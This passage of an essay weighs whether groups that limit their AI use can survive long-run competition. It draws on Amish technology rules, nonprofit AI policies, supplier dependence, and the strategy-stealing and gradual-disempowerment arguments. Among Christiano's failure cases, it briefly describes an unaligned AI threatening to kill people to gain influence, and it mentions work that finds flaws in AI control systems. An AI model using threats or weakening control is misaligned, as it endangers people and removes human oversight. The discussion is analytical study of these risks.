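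American law treats joint refusals differently depending on who is refusing. Congress exempted unions from the antitrust laws in 1914, so writers can agree to stop work. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protected a boycott of white-owned shops by Black residents of a Mississippi county, because they were seeking political change. Competing businesses that agree to hold back have no such general protection. In 1978 the Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety.

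That ruling makes it harder for laboratories to defend a slowdown as a safety measure. The subscribers still have to prove an agreement, and courts usually require more than similar public statements. Four executives who praise the same essay may only be giving their opinions. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators looks more like a bargain, although it concerned inspection rather than speed.

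Even a weak case can make companies cautious, because a plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit can collect three times its losses. If a court decided that a slowdown had made subscriptions worth $1 a month less to 10 million people, the losses over a year would be $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million. A conditional pledge may add to the risk, since a promise to slow down if a competitor does so is easy to mistake for an offer.

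Amodei had anticipated this difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also says that AI "could kill us all", but he objects to leaving its safety to private deals between powerful companies. A law that limited every laboratory would meet that objection, and companies would not be conspiring by obeying it. The subscribers say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

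## Selective use and dependence on suppliers

A law or a joint slowdown may take years, and in the meantime a small group has to tell its staff how they may use AI. Most groups allow it for some tasks and refuse it for others. The Amish, a Christian community of more than 300,000 people in the United States and Canada, have made similar decisions about technology for over a century.

### How the Amish decide

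Donald Kraybill, a sociologist who has written many books about the Amish, describes them as negotiating with technology rather than rejecting it. In WFDD's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful*, he explains that members try out a new device before anyone rules on it. The trial can last decades. In Commonweal's *Opting Out*, he recalls that some fifty years after telephones reached the Amish, a grandmother told him the telephone was "still on probation".

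During the trial, people pay more attention to how the device affects the community than to how much work it saves. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s but disconnected them in 1910, after gossip over the lines started quarrels, according to Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand*. Families then put up shared phone booths at the ends of their lanes.

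Each church district, a congregation of 75 to 150 people, makes the decision. Members review its rules twice a year, before communion, and anyone who wants a change has to make the case for it. Kraybill says leaders make the final decision, but Nolt, who has written a book with him, says a bishop can speed up or delay a decision but can't make it for the church, where every baptised man and woman has an equal vote.

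Many Amish rules let members use a technology but not own it. An Amish man may ride in a hired car but not own one, or use a computer at the public library but not keep one at home. Someone who has to find a driver makes fewer trips and depends on a neighbour for each of them, so the car does less to scatter the community. The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes how one settlement applied the same thinking to mobile phones. A work crew shares a "black-box phone" that is deliberately bulky, has no texting or internet, and lets everyone nearby hear the conversation.

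These rules hold largely because neighbours can see when someone breaks them and the penalties are serious. At baptism, usually in their late teens or early twenties, members promise to follow the church's rules for life. Anyone who leaves after that faces excommunication and shunning, and may have to sit at a separate table at a family wedding. Even so, 85–90% of young people join. A device that fits in a pocket is much harder to control. Nolt reports that in 2014 an Amish businessman warned a group of young people that smartphones make choices private, so the community can no longer help with them. Many of his listeners already had smartphones, as did many of their parents.

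A campaign group has very little of this. Its staff may leave after a few years, they can use a chatbot without colleagues seeing, and the group can do nothing worse than fire them. It can recover some visibility by giving all staff one shared AI account with a history everyone can read, which would serve the same purpose as the phone at the end of the lane.

The Amish population also grew from about 6,000 in 1900 to more than 285,000 by 2014, but this is weak evidence that their technology rules work, because much of the growth came from families having six to eight children.

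### Five rules and how they fail

A group can let staff use AI internally but not in anything it publishes, as WeMove Europe mostly does. The group still gets help with research and avoids most of the trust penalty. The rule usually fails when work moves from one person to another. For example, if a researcher asks a chatbot to summarise a report and a campaigner pastes two sentences of the summary into a press release, the group has broken a public promise it didn't have to make. Supporters may mind that more than open use of AI.

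Another option is to use AI only when a group has to answer an opponent's AI. This limits how much ground the group loses to its opponent without making it the one that started the escalation. But in the contest model, a rival's adoption is seldom a reason to adopt, so the rule mainly suits groups whose supporters will forgive AI only once the other side has used it. The group must also know what its opponent is doing, and in CiviClick's case outsiders still don't know. A group that found out ten days before a vote would have to respond with a tool its staff had never used. The rule works better for reading comments than for writing them. A group could have AI sort 20,000 comments and find the near-duplicates without using it to generate any.

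Running an open-weight model on the group's own machines reduces its dependence on a supplier. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, the numbers that training produces, and no company can later withdraw the copy or raise its price. The group's files also stay in the office. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 15 gigabytes, so a good laptop can run it. However, the best commercial models are more capable, and somebody has to keep the machine secure and the software up to date. If only one employee can do that, the group depends on that employee. Running the model locally also won't satisfy supporters who object to AI itself.

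Keeping confidential data out of external AI systems protects it from leaks and from court orders requiring the supplier to hand it over. Groups that follow this rule lose some of AI's most valuable uses, since confidential files are often the ones staff most need to search. The rule fails mostly because people misjudge what is confidential. For example, deleting a witness's name does little to hide their identity if the file still gives the village, the date and the injury. Companies also build AI into email and video calls, so an employee can send a conversation to a model without meaning to. A list of specific folders and meetings to keep out of AI systems is easier to follow than a rule that covers anything "confidential".

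Finally, a group can set a date for reviewing its rules, so that neither a refusal nor a permission outlasts the reasons for it. By then, however, staff may depend on a tool so heavily that the group has to keep it. Lancaster's Amish managed to disconnect their telephones, but most offices would struggle to do the same. It would help if permissions lapsed on the review date unless the group renewed them, and if the group wrote down in advance what evidence would change its mind.

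### Free staff and free software

Rules like these are harder to keep when a supplier is paying for the AI. In June 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Corps, a $150 million programme that will place 1,000 people early in their careers with at least 400 American nonprofits for a year each. Anthropic pays each fellow $85,000 and benefits, according to its *Claude Corps*. The first hundred or so were due to start in October. Varela's *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence* reports that OpenAI's foundation announced a $50 million commitment, also in June. It puts the value of the AI companies' grants and free staffing at hundreds of millions of dollars.

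Many nonprofits badly need the help. Gamboa (2026) reports in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* that most of the 25,000 nonprofits using Anthropic's discounted service have fewer than ten staff. At one of them, Allies Against Slavery in Texas, the only government affairs employee used Claude to analyse more than 750 state policies on trafficking. A food bank north of Houston says the savings from Claude let it feed more people. In *Undark*, Moore and Ogbunu call for public experts who don't depend on company profits and could help communities decide when to use AI. Until such experts exist, a supplier's own trainees may be the only help a small charity can get.

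Critics ask what the companies get in return. Direct sales are probably a small part of it. Hosts must already subscribe to Claude's nonprofit service, but even if all 25,000 nonprofits had ten users paying $20 a month, Anthropic would take in $60 million a year, which is little for a company valued at $965 billion. Goodwill may be worth more. The NonProfit Times' *Anthropic Launches ‘Claude Corps’ With $150M Pledge* points out that Anthropic announced the programme ten days after submitting a draft filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) quotes two views of the programme. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says it is meant to help people benefit from AI while managing its risks. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, says that "the fox can't guard the henhouse"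 and that the public should decide what AI companies owe it.

A gift can also leave a charity dependent on the giver. The Next Web warns that hosts will build their work around Claude and end up with systems tied to Anthropic. In some ways the programme's terms are fairer than that suggests, because the host decides what data the fellow can see and owns whatever the fellow builds. But the host has to maintain those tools after the fellow leaves. Of the $150,000 that Anthropic is spending per fellow, at most $2,500 is credit for Claude, so at the end of the year the charity mainly loses a full-time worker who understood the system.

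In May 2025 Microsoft told about 400,000 nonprofits that it was withdrawing long-standing free licences for some of its office software, and many had roughly two months to respond. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Microsoft Axes Free 365 Software for Nonprofits* cites an estimate that this would cost a 20-person organisation $1,320 a year. Microsoft kept a simpler version free and offered discounts of up to 75% on the rest, so most could cope. A charity that had built its casework around a free AI system might have much more to rebuild if the supplier withdrew it.

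Governments can interrupt a service too. The day after Anthropic announced Claude Corps, the US Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, and the company had to switch them off for every customer until July. In 2025 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Karim Khan, lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denies that it suspended services to the court, but the court is now moving to open-source software, according to TechRadar's *The International Criminal Court is ditching Microsoft software*. A human-rights group that criticises powerful governments should take the risk of such interruptions seriously, even if its supplier is friendly.

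The offers might also buy agreement. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched donations from the foundations of large American companies with comments on proposed federal rules between 2003 and 2016. In the year after a donation, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the donor also commented on. Its comments were also more similar to the donor's than other nonprofits' comments were. When recent grantees had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comments. The researchers compared each company and nonprofit with the same pair at other times, so a long-standing shared interest can't explain the pattern.

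The harsh reading is that nonprofits sell their opinions. Companies may instead give money to groups that already agree with them just when a rule is coming up, so that the money only helps those groups speak. Bertrand and colleagues think companies would find it hard to time their grants so precisely. They add that even if companies managed this, regulators could be misled, because regulators assume a nonprofit's support is independent and rarely know about the grant.

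The study looked at ordinary corporate grants, not at AI companies or free staff, and food banks seldom comment on technology rules. The risk is larger for groups that campaign on AI, surveillance or labour. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans a separate fund, worth 5% of its shares, that won't pay for lobbying or political giving. That limit is sensible, but many of the grants in the study were also ordinary charitable gifts. The fund will also be part of the company, in a legal form that requires less disclosure than a foundation. A charity that accepts help from an AI company can address part of the problem by mentioning the gift whenever it comments on AI policy.

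### Access Now leaves the table

Groups often accept ties to AI companies because they expect influence in return. Access Now, a global digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI for this reason. Large technology companies founded the Partnership in 2016 to discuss good practice with researchers and campaigners. Access Now wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped to help set evidence-based policies and create ways to hold companies to account.

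Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year. In its letter, the group said that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the partnership and that the group had found no change in member companies' attitudes. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, and saw no prospect of the partnership adopting that position.

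Events outside the partnership support the resignation letter, though it is only one member's account and a year is a short trial. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell such systems to American police forces until there was a federal law. All three had helped to found the partnership. They acted within days of one another during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, after years of criticism from researchers and campaigners. Meetings inside the partnership may have contributed, but the timing suggests that public pressure did more.

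Other members had aims that companies could more easily accept. In *WITNESS joins the Partnership on AI*, Gregory explains that WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video, joined to influence how companies deal with deepfakes and misinformation. In 2023 the partnership published guidelines on AI-made media, with WITNESS, OpenAI and TikTok among the first supporters. The guidelines are voluntary, and the companies might have adopted something similar anyway, but WITNESS came closer to getting what it wanted than Access Now did.

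A group that joins a body alongside companies can influence how they do things they are willing to change, but it is unlikely to win a ban on something they sell, particularly if the body seeks consensus. The group's presence also makes the body look more independent, which benefits the companies whether or not they listen. Andreotti, who argues for engaging with AI to redirect it, concedes that people who do so can mistake access for agency. A group can guard against this by writing down, before it joins, what should change and by when, and by leaving if it doesn't.

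### One group, four tasks

Suppose a human-rights group with eight staff documents police violence and takes cases to court. It might make the following decisions and review them in six months.

| Task | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | Use AI, but search leaked files only on the group's own machine | The model misses important pages in a test |
| Fundraising letters | Staff write them | AI would save far more time than it does now |
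| Witness interviews | A person asks the questions and a local model transcribes the recording | Witnesses object, or the transcripts contain serious errors |
| Public images | No AI-generated images | Nothing likely within six months |

The group has 40,000 pages of police records. At a page a minute, one person would need 667 hours, or about 17 weeks, to read them. If a model picks out 1,200 pages, that person can read those in 20 hours and spend another five on a random 300 of the pages it rejected. If none of the 300 matter, the group can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected pages do. That could still be almost 400 pages, so the search is a good way to find evidence but a poor basis for telling a court that none exists. The police have lawyers who can search too, so refusing to use a model for this would put the group at a disadvantage. The group can put records that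 are already public into the strongest commercial model. A Claude Corps fellow could help with those records, as long as the group discloses the fellowship whenever it comments on how police use AI.

The letters matter much less. If four letters a year bring in $60,000 and AI saves two hours on each, the group saves $320 a year at $40 an hour. A drop in donations of just over half of one per cent would cancel that saving, and supporters who give because a particular person wrote to them might well cut their giving by that much. Grant applications could be different, because AI might let the group send twice as many, and foundations mostly judge the plan.

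Interviews need a human interviewer, who can notice when a witness is frightened and stop. Typing up an hour of speech takes roughly four hours, so transcribing 60 hour-long interviews a year takes about 240 hours. If a local model produces the transcripts and a person spends an hour and a half checking each one, the work takes about 90 hours. The checking is essential because these models sometimes insert words that nobody said. The recordings never go to an outside company, however good its terms, because a leak could get a witness arrested and a review six months later could not undo that.

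The group's whole case depends on people believing its photographs. In 2023, Amnesty International posted AI-generated pictures of police violence in Colombia. It labelled them and said it wanted to avoid exposing real protesters, but took them down after critics pointed out that they could cast doubt on genuine evidence. The small group also needs to protect people, and can do so by blurring faces or commissioning drawings that nobody would mistake for photographs.

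## Whether values that hold back survive long competition

The human-rights group can correct a bad rule at its next six-monthly review. Losses that compound over decades are harder to correct, and the contest model leaves them out. Over such periods, each side's growth rate matters most.

### A gap that compounds

Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One accepts every useful tool and grows by 6% a year, while the other refuses some and grows by 3%. After 50 years, the slower group has 4.4 times its starting resources and the faster one has 18.4 times. The slower group's share of the total has fallen from 50% to 19%, and after a century it is 5%.

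The selection argument against holding back is that if groups that accept every useful tool grow faster, their values come to dominate, whatever the merit of those values. This can happen without anyone attacking the slower group or winning over its members.

The 19% figure assumes the growth gap stays the same for 50 years, neither group runs into a limit, and no law protects the slower one. The table changes these assumptions one at a time.

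| What happens | Slower group's share after 50 years |
|---|---|
| The gap lasts throughout | 19% |
| The slower group adopts the same tools after 10 years | 43% |
| The faster group stops growing at five times its original size | 47% |
| A law transfers a quarter of the faster group's yearly growth to the slower group | 50% |

A group that refuses AI for ten years and then grows as fast as its rivals suffers a single, limited loss. A limit on growth can help it even more. If each group farms its own valley, the faster one eventually runs out of land while the slower one is still expanding. But if both expand into the same unclaimed land, the faster group may take it all before the slower one gets there.

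The argument also assumes that tools determine growth and that a group's values grow along with its resources. The Amish refuse many useful technologies, yet their population grew by about 3.4% a year between 1900 and 2014, partly because they have large families, compared with about 1.3% for the whole American population. A company can grow much faster than that and still lose all of its founders' values after three changes of management.

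People also disagree about whether a shrinking share is a loss. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It can lose its resources and die out, or it can survive undiminished while its share of the world keeps falling. Bostrom considers the second outcome a disaster too, because others use up resources that could have supported something worthwhile. That follows if a group wants to shape the whole world, but a community that only wants to live by its own rules could be content with 5% of a much richer world, provided whoever holds the rest leaves it alone.

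### Copying whatever works

A group with good aims might avoid the loss by copying its most successful rival. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, examined this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The paper considers an AI whose goals conflict with what people want (an unaligned AI). The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much influence. That influence must be flexible, meaning people can decide later how to use it.

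The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrated the assumption in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, with a utilitarian competing against an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The utilitarian can gather resources the same way the AI does and differ only in how they are spent at the end. If people with good aims hold 99% of the world's resources and the AI holds 1%, they can divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group can copy its strategy. Together they should keep about 99%.

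The assumption is only that a matching strategy exists, so it doesn't protect a group that declines to use that strategy. In the growth example, the slower group could have kept half the total by adopting the same tools, but it refused and ended up with 19%.

The assumption can also fail for groups that do try to keep up. Christiano gives several ways this could happen:

- Aligning AI may be difficult. People can't copy a plan that relies on a very capable AI if they can't get such an AI to pursue their own aims.
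- People are fragile. An AI could threaten to kill them, and they might have no equivalent threat to make in return.
- Many people care more about the near future than about the distant one, so they spend resources that an AI would invest. Christiano expects this to give the AI a one-time advantage, not one that keeps growing.
- Some people won't try to keep control. They may opt out of the competition, or hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

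Christiano is especially worried about people handing over their resources, and thinks they would do better to opt out. Opting out gives rivals a larger share of influence, but people who trust the wrong AI may also lose what they already had. A group that can't tell whether a powerful system is trustworthy may therefore do better to refuse it, even if it loses ground every year.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected in the comments that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value. Dai also argued that an AI that respects its user's wishes will respect the user's mistakes too, which rivals can exploit. Dai added that people may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that the AI should act on what its users would want after reflection, such as staying in control of their company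 and its profits, and needn't follow their first idea for making money.

Carlsmith adds that some values may themselves be a handicap. A group that won't lie can't copy a rival that wins by lying. The British persuasion experiments suggested that a campaign that checks its facts may do extra work without gaining votes. Groups that stop to reflect, or that protect vulnerable people, can fall behind for similar reasons.

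Carlsmith's extreme case is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else, even making paperclips, would find this very wasteful. Rivals who all dislike waste can agree to stop, but they can't make that agreement with a locust, because consuming resources is its goal. He doesn't claim that such agents are likely. How much they would matter also depends on whether defence is easier than attack, since a slower group that can hold its territory needn't match a locust's speed.

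### What keeping up can remove

A group can keep its share of resources and still lose what it wanted them for. Bostrom describes two ways this might happen in a distant future where people can copy their minds into computers. In the first, these minds start paying specialist programs to do their arithmetic, then to write for them, and eventually to make their personal decisions. More efficient rivals gradually displace those who insist on doing such things for themselves. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious. In the second, people remain conscious but give up friendship, art and play for endless dull work, because leisure slows them down.

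Value erosion is the gradual loss of a group's aims as it adapts to competition. Bostrom intends his scenarios to undermine the comfortable belief that evolution tends towards things we would consider good, and he does not predict that either will happen.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence over economies and governments even if no minds are copied and every AI does exactly as its operators ask. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Wages make up around 60% of American national income, and governments rely on ordinary people for taxes, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears. States that live on oil revenue already tend to be less accountable to their citizens than states that live on taxes. A government funded by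 taxes on AI companies could also become less accountable.

Attempts to protect people can also make them more vulnerable. If a government replaces lost wages with a payment to every citizen, nobody goes hungry, but citizens come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of those profits on shaping laws and public opinion in favour of automation.

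Something similar could happen within a small organisation. Suppose a charity relies on 200 volunteers to write letters and run stalls, so its directors have to listen to them. If AI agents take over that work and one large donor pays for the agents, the directors can ignore the volunteers. The charity may win more campaigns, but they may not be the campaigns its members would have chosen.

In the growth example, a group that keeps up with its rival holds 50% of the total after 50 years, while one that refuses AI holds 19%. If the group that keeps up shifts 1% of its remaining commitment to other aims each year, it retains about 60% of that commitment, so 30% of the total still serves the original cause. If it shifts 3% a year, only 11% does. Keeping up and refusing serve the cause equally if the shift is about 1.9% a year, which a group could easily miss. This calculation favors refusing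 because it assumes that refusing causes no erosion, though a shrinking group may also abandon its aims to survive.

Neither Bostrom nor Kulveit and colleagues think that one group or country can solve this by holding back. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the strongest economies may end up where people have the least power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinate. Bostrom would tax efficient but worthless activities and subsidise valuable ones, which costs less than a ban. However, a country that did this alone would fall behind those that didn't. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control the process, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading states.

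Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some limits on competition, but warns that whoever enforces them could become a tyrant or end growth and discovery. Bostrom also considers what might happen if rivals fought over resources without a singleton. Unlike plants and animals, they could form alliances, so a slower group might survive by joining the winning side early in return for a lasting guarantee of its security. But Bostrom calls this "a costly and risky detour", since the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton.

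### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that stories of gradual decline leave out organised opposition. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and hardly anything pushes back. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. But people argue about new technologies, form movements for and against them, and sometimes reverse course. A serious conflict over AI could begin well before the most powerful systems arrive, because people expect them.

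The opposition to data centres and the calls for a moratorium on advanced AI support this. But Jedlička shows only that decline isn't inevitable, not that resistance will succeed. Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that people lose the means to resist as AI replaces them, since a strike achieves little when machines can do the work. Both could be right at different times. Hollywood's writers won limits on AI in 2023, when studios still needed them, but a movement that waits until AI can replace its members will have much less to bargain with.

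Jedlička also points out that a belief can help bring about what it predicts, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The selection argument could work the same way. If every cautious group believes that caution is doomed, each will abandon it, including those that would have survived. Bostrom likewise expects some societies to give up valuable activities before any rival has overtaken them, because they foresee the competition.

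### Speeding up the helpful tools

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, proposes speeding up the development of three kinds of AI tool that might make competition itself less dangerous. The first would improve people's judgement, for example by forecasting the effects of new technology or checking facts. The second would help rivals coordinate, by finding agreements they could all accept or by checking, without exposing anyone's secrets, that each side keeps its word. The third would defend against particular dangers, with better computer security, early warning of epidemics and automated research into AI safety.

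Companies will probably build many of these tools eventually, so the aim is to get them sooner. Groups can collect examples of good work to train AI on, create tests that show developers what to improve, or make a tool easy enough for officials to use. They can also persuade laboratories to devote computing power to these tools. Even a small gain in time could matter. If AI will be able to design a dangerous virus in 12 months and a screening system will be ready in 14, finishing the system three months sooner would put it in place a month before the threat.

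Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this work is easier than delaying dangerous AI because one group can do it alone. Suppose ten developers agree to hold back and each has a 10% chance of breaking the agreement. The chance that at least one breaks it is 65%, and one may be enough to release the technology. If ten teams instead try to build a useful verification tool and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is also 65%, and one success is enough to help everybody. They add that slowing a technology means opposing people who want it, whereas few people object to better forecasts. They suggest that about 30% of those working to prevent existential catastrophe should concentrate on such tools.

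The obvious objection is that all this contributes to general progress in AI. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI should regard speeding up public progress towards it as plainly bad. Conjecture accepts that extreme circumstances might justify it, but thinks people use that excuse far too readily, often by saying that others would make the same advances anyway. This worry has a precedent in the safety research that later helped turn language models into popular products.

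According to Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), how much building an AI tool speeds up AI progress depends on the tool. Automated negotiation is far from core AI research. It might attract investment to the field, but it would also draw talented people away from building stronger models, so the net effect on the pace of AI is probably very small. Automated safety research is more likely to speed up progress, because a system that can do it may also be good at making AI more powerful. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would weigh that harm against the benefit. If each month of lost preparation adds half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, a tool that cuts the risk by one point is worth building only if it brings powerful AI forward by less than two months. Nobody can estimate either the harm or the benefit with much confidence.

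A comment on the LessWrong post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* suggests that speeding up general AI progress is the smaller worry for safety researchers, since AI companies are already pushing it as hard as they can. Researchers could do more harm by developing an ability nobody else is working on, such as finding the flaws in systems meant to keep AI under control.

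Some of the tools could also be misused. Forethought acknowledges that better coordination could help a small clique seize and keep power. A tool that makes promises believable also makes threats believable, and it could bind people to a decision they later regret. The same team has since worked on designs intended to favour defence. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) covers tools for strategic awareness and for providing assurance, as well as for coordination.

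Working tools for checking agreements would weaken one assumption behind the selection argument. Countries could agree to tax or limit the most corrosive uses of AI and check whether others complied, so a cautious country would not have to fall behind. A group that refuses all AI can call for such an agreement but can't build or test the tools. It could still help by sharing records of how its staff reached good decisions, though it would then be contributing to AI that it refuses to use.
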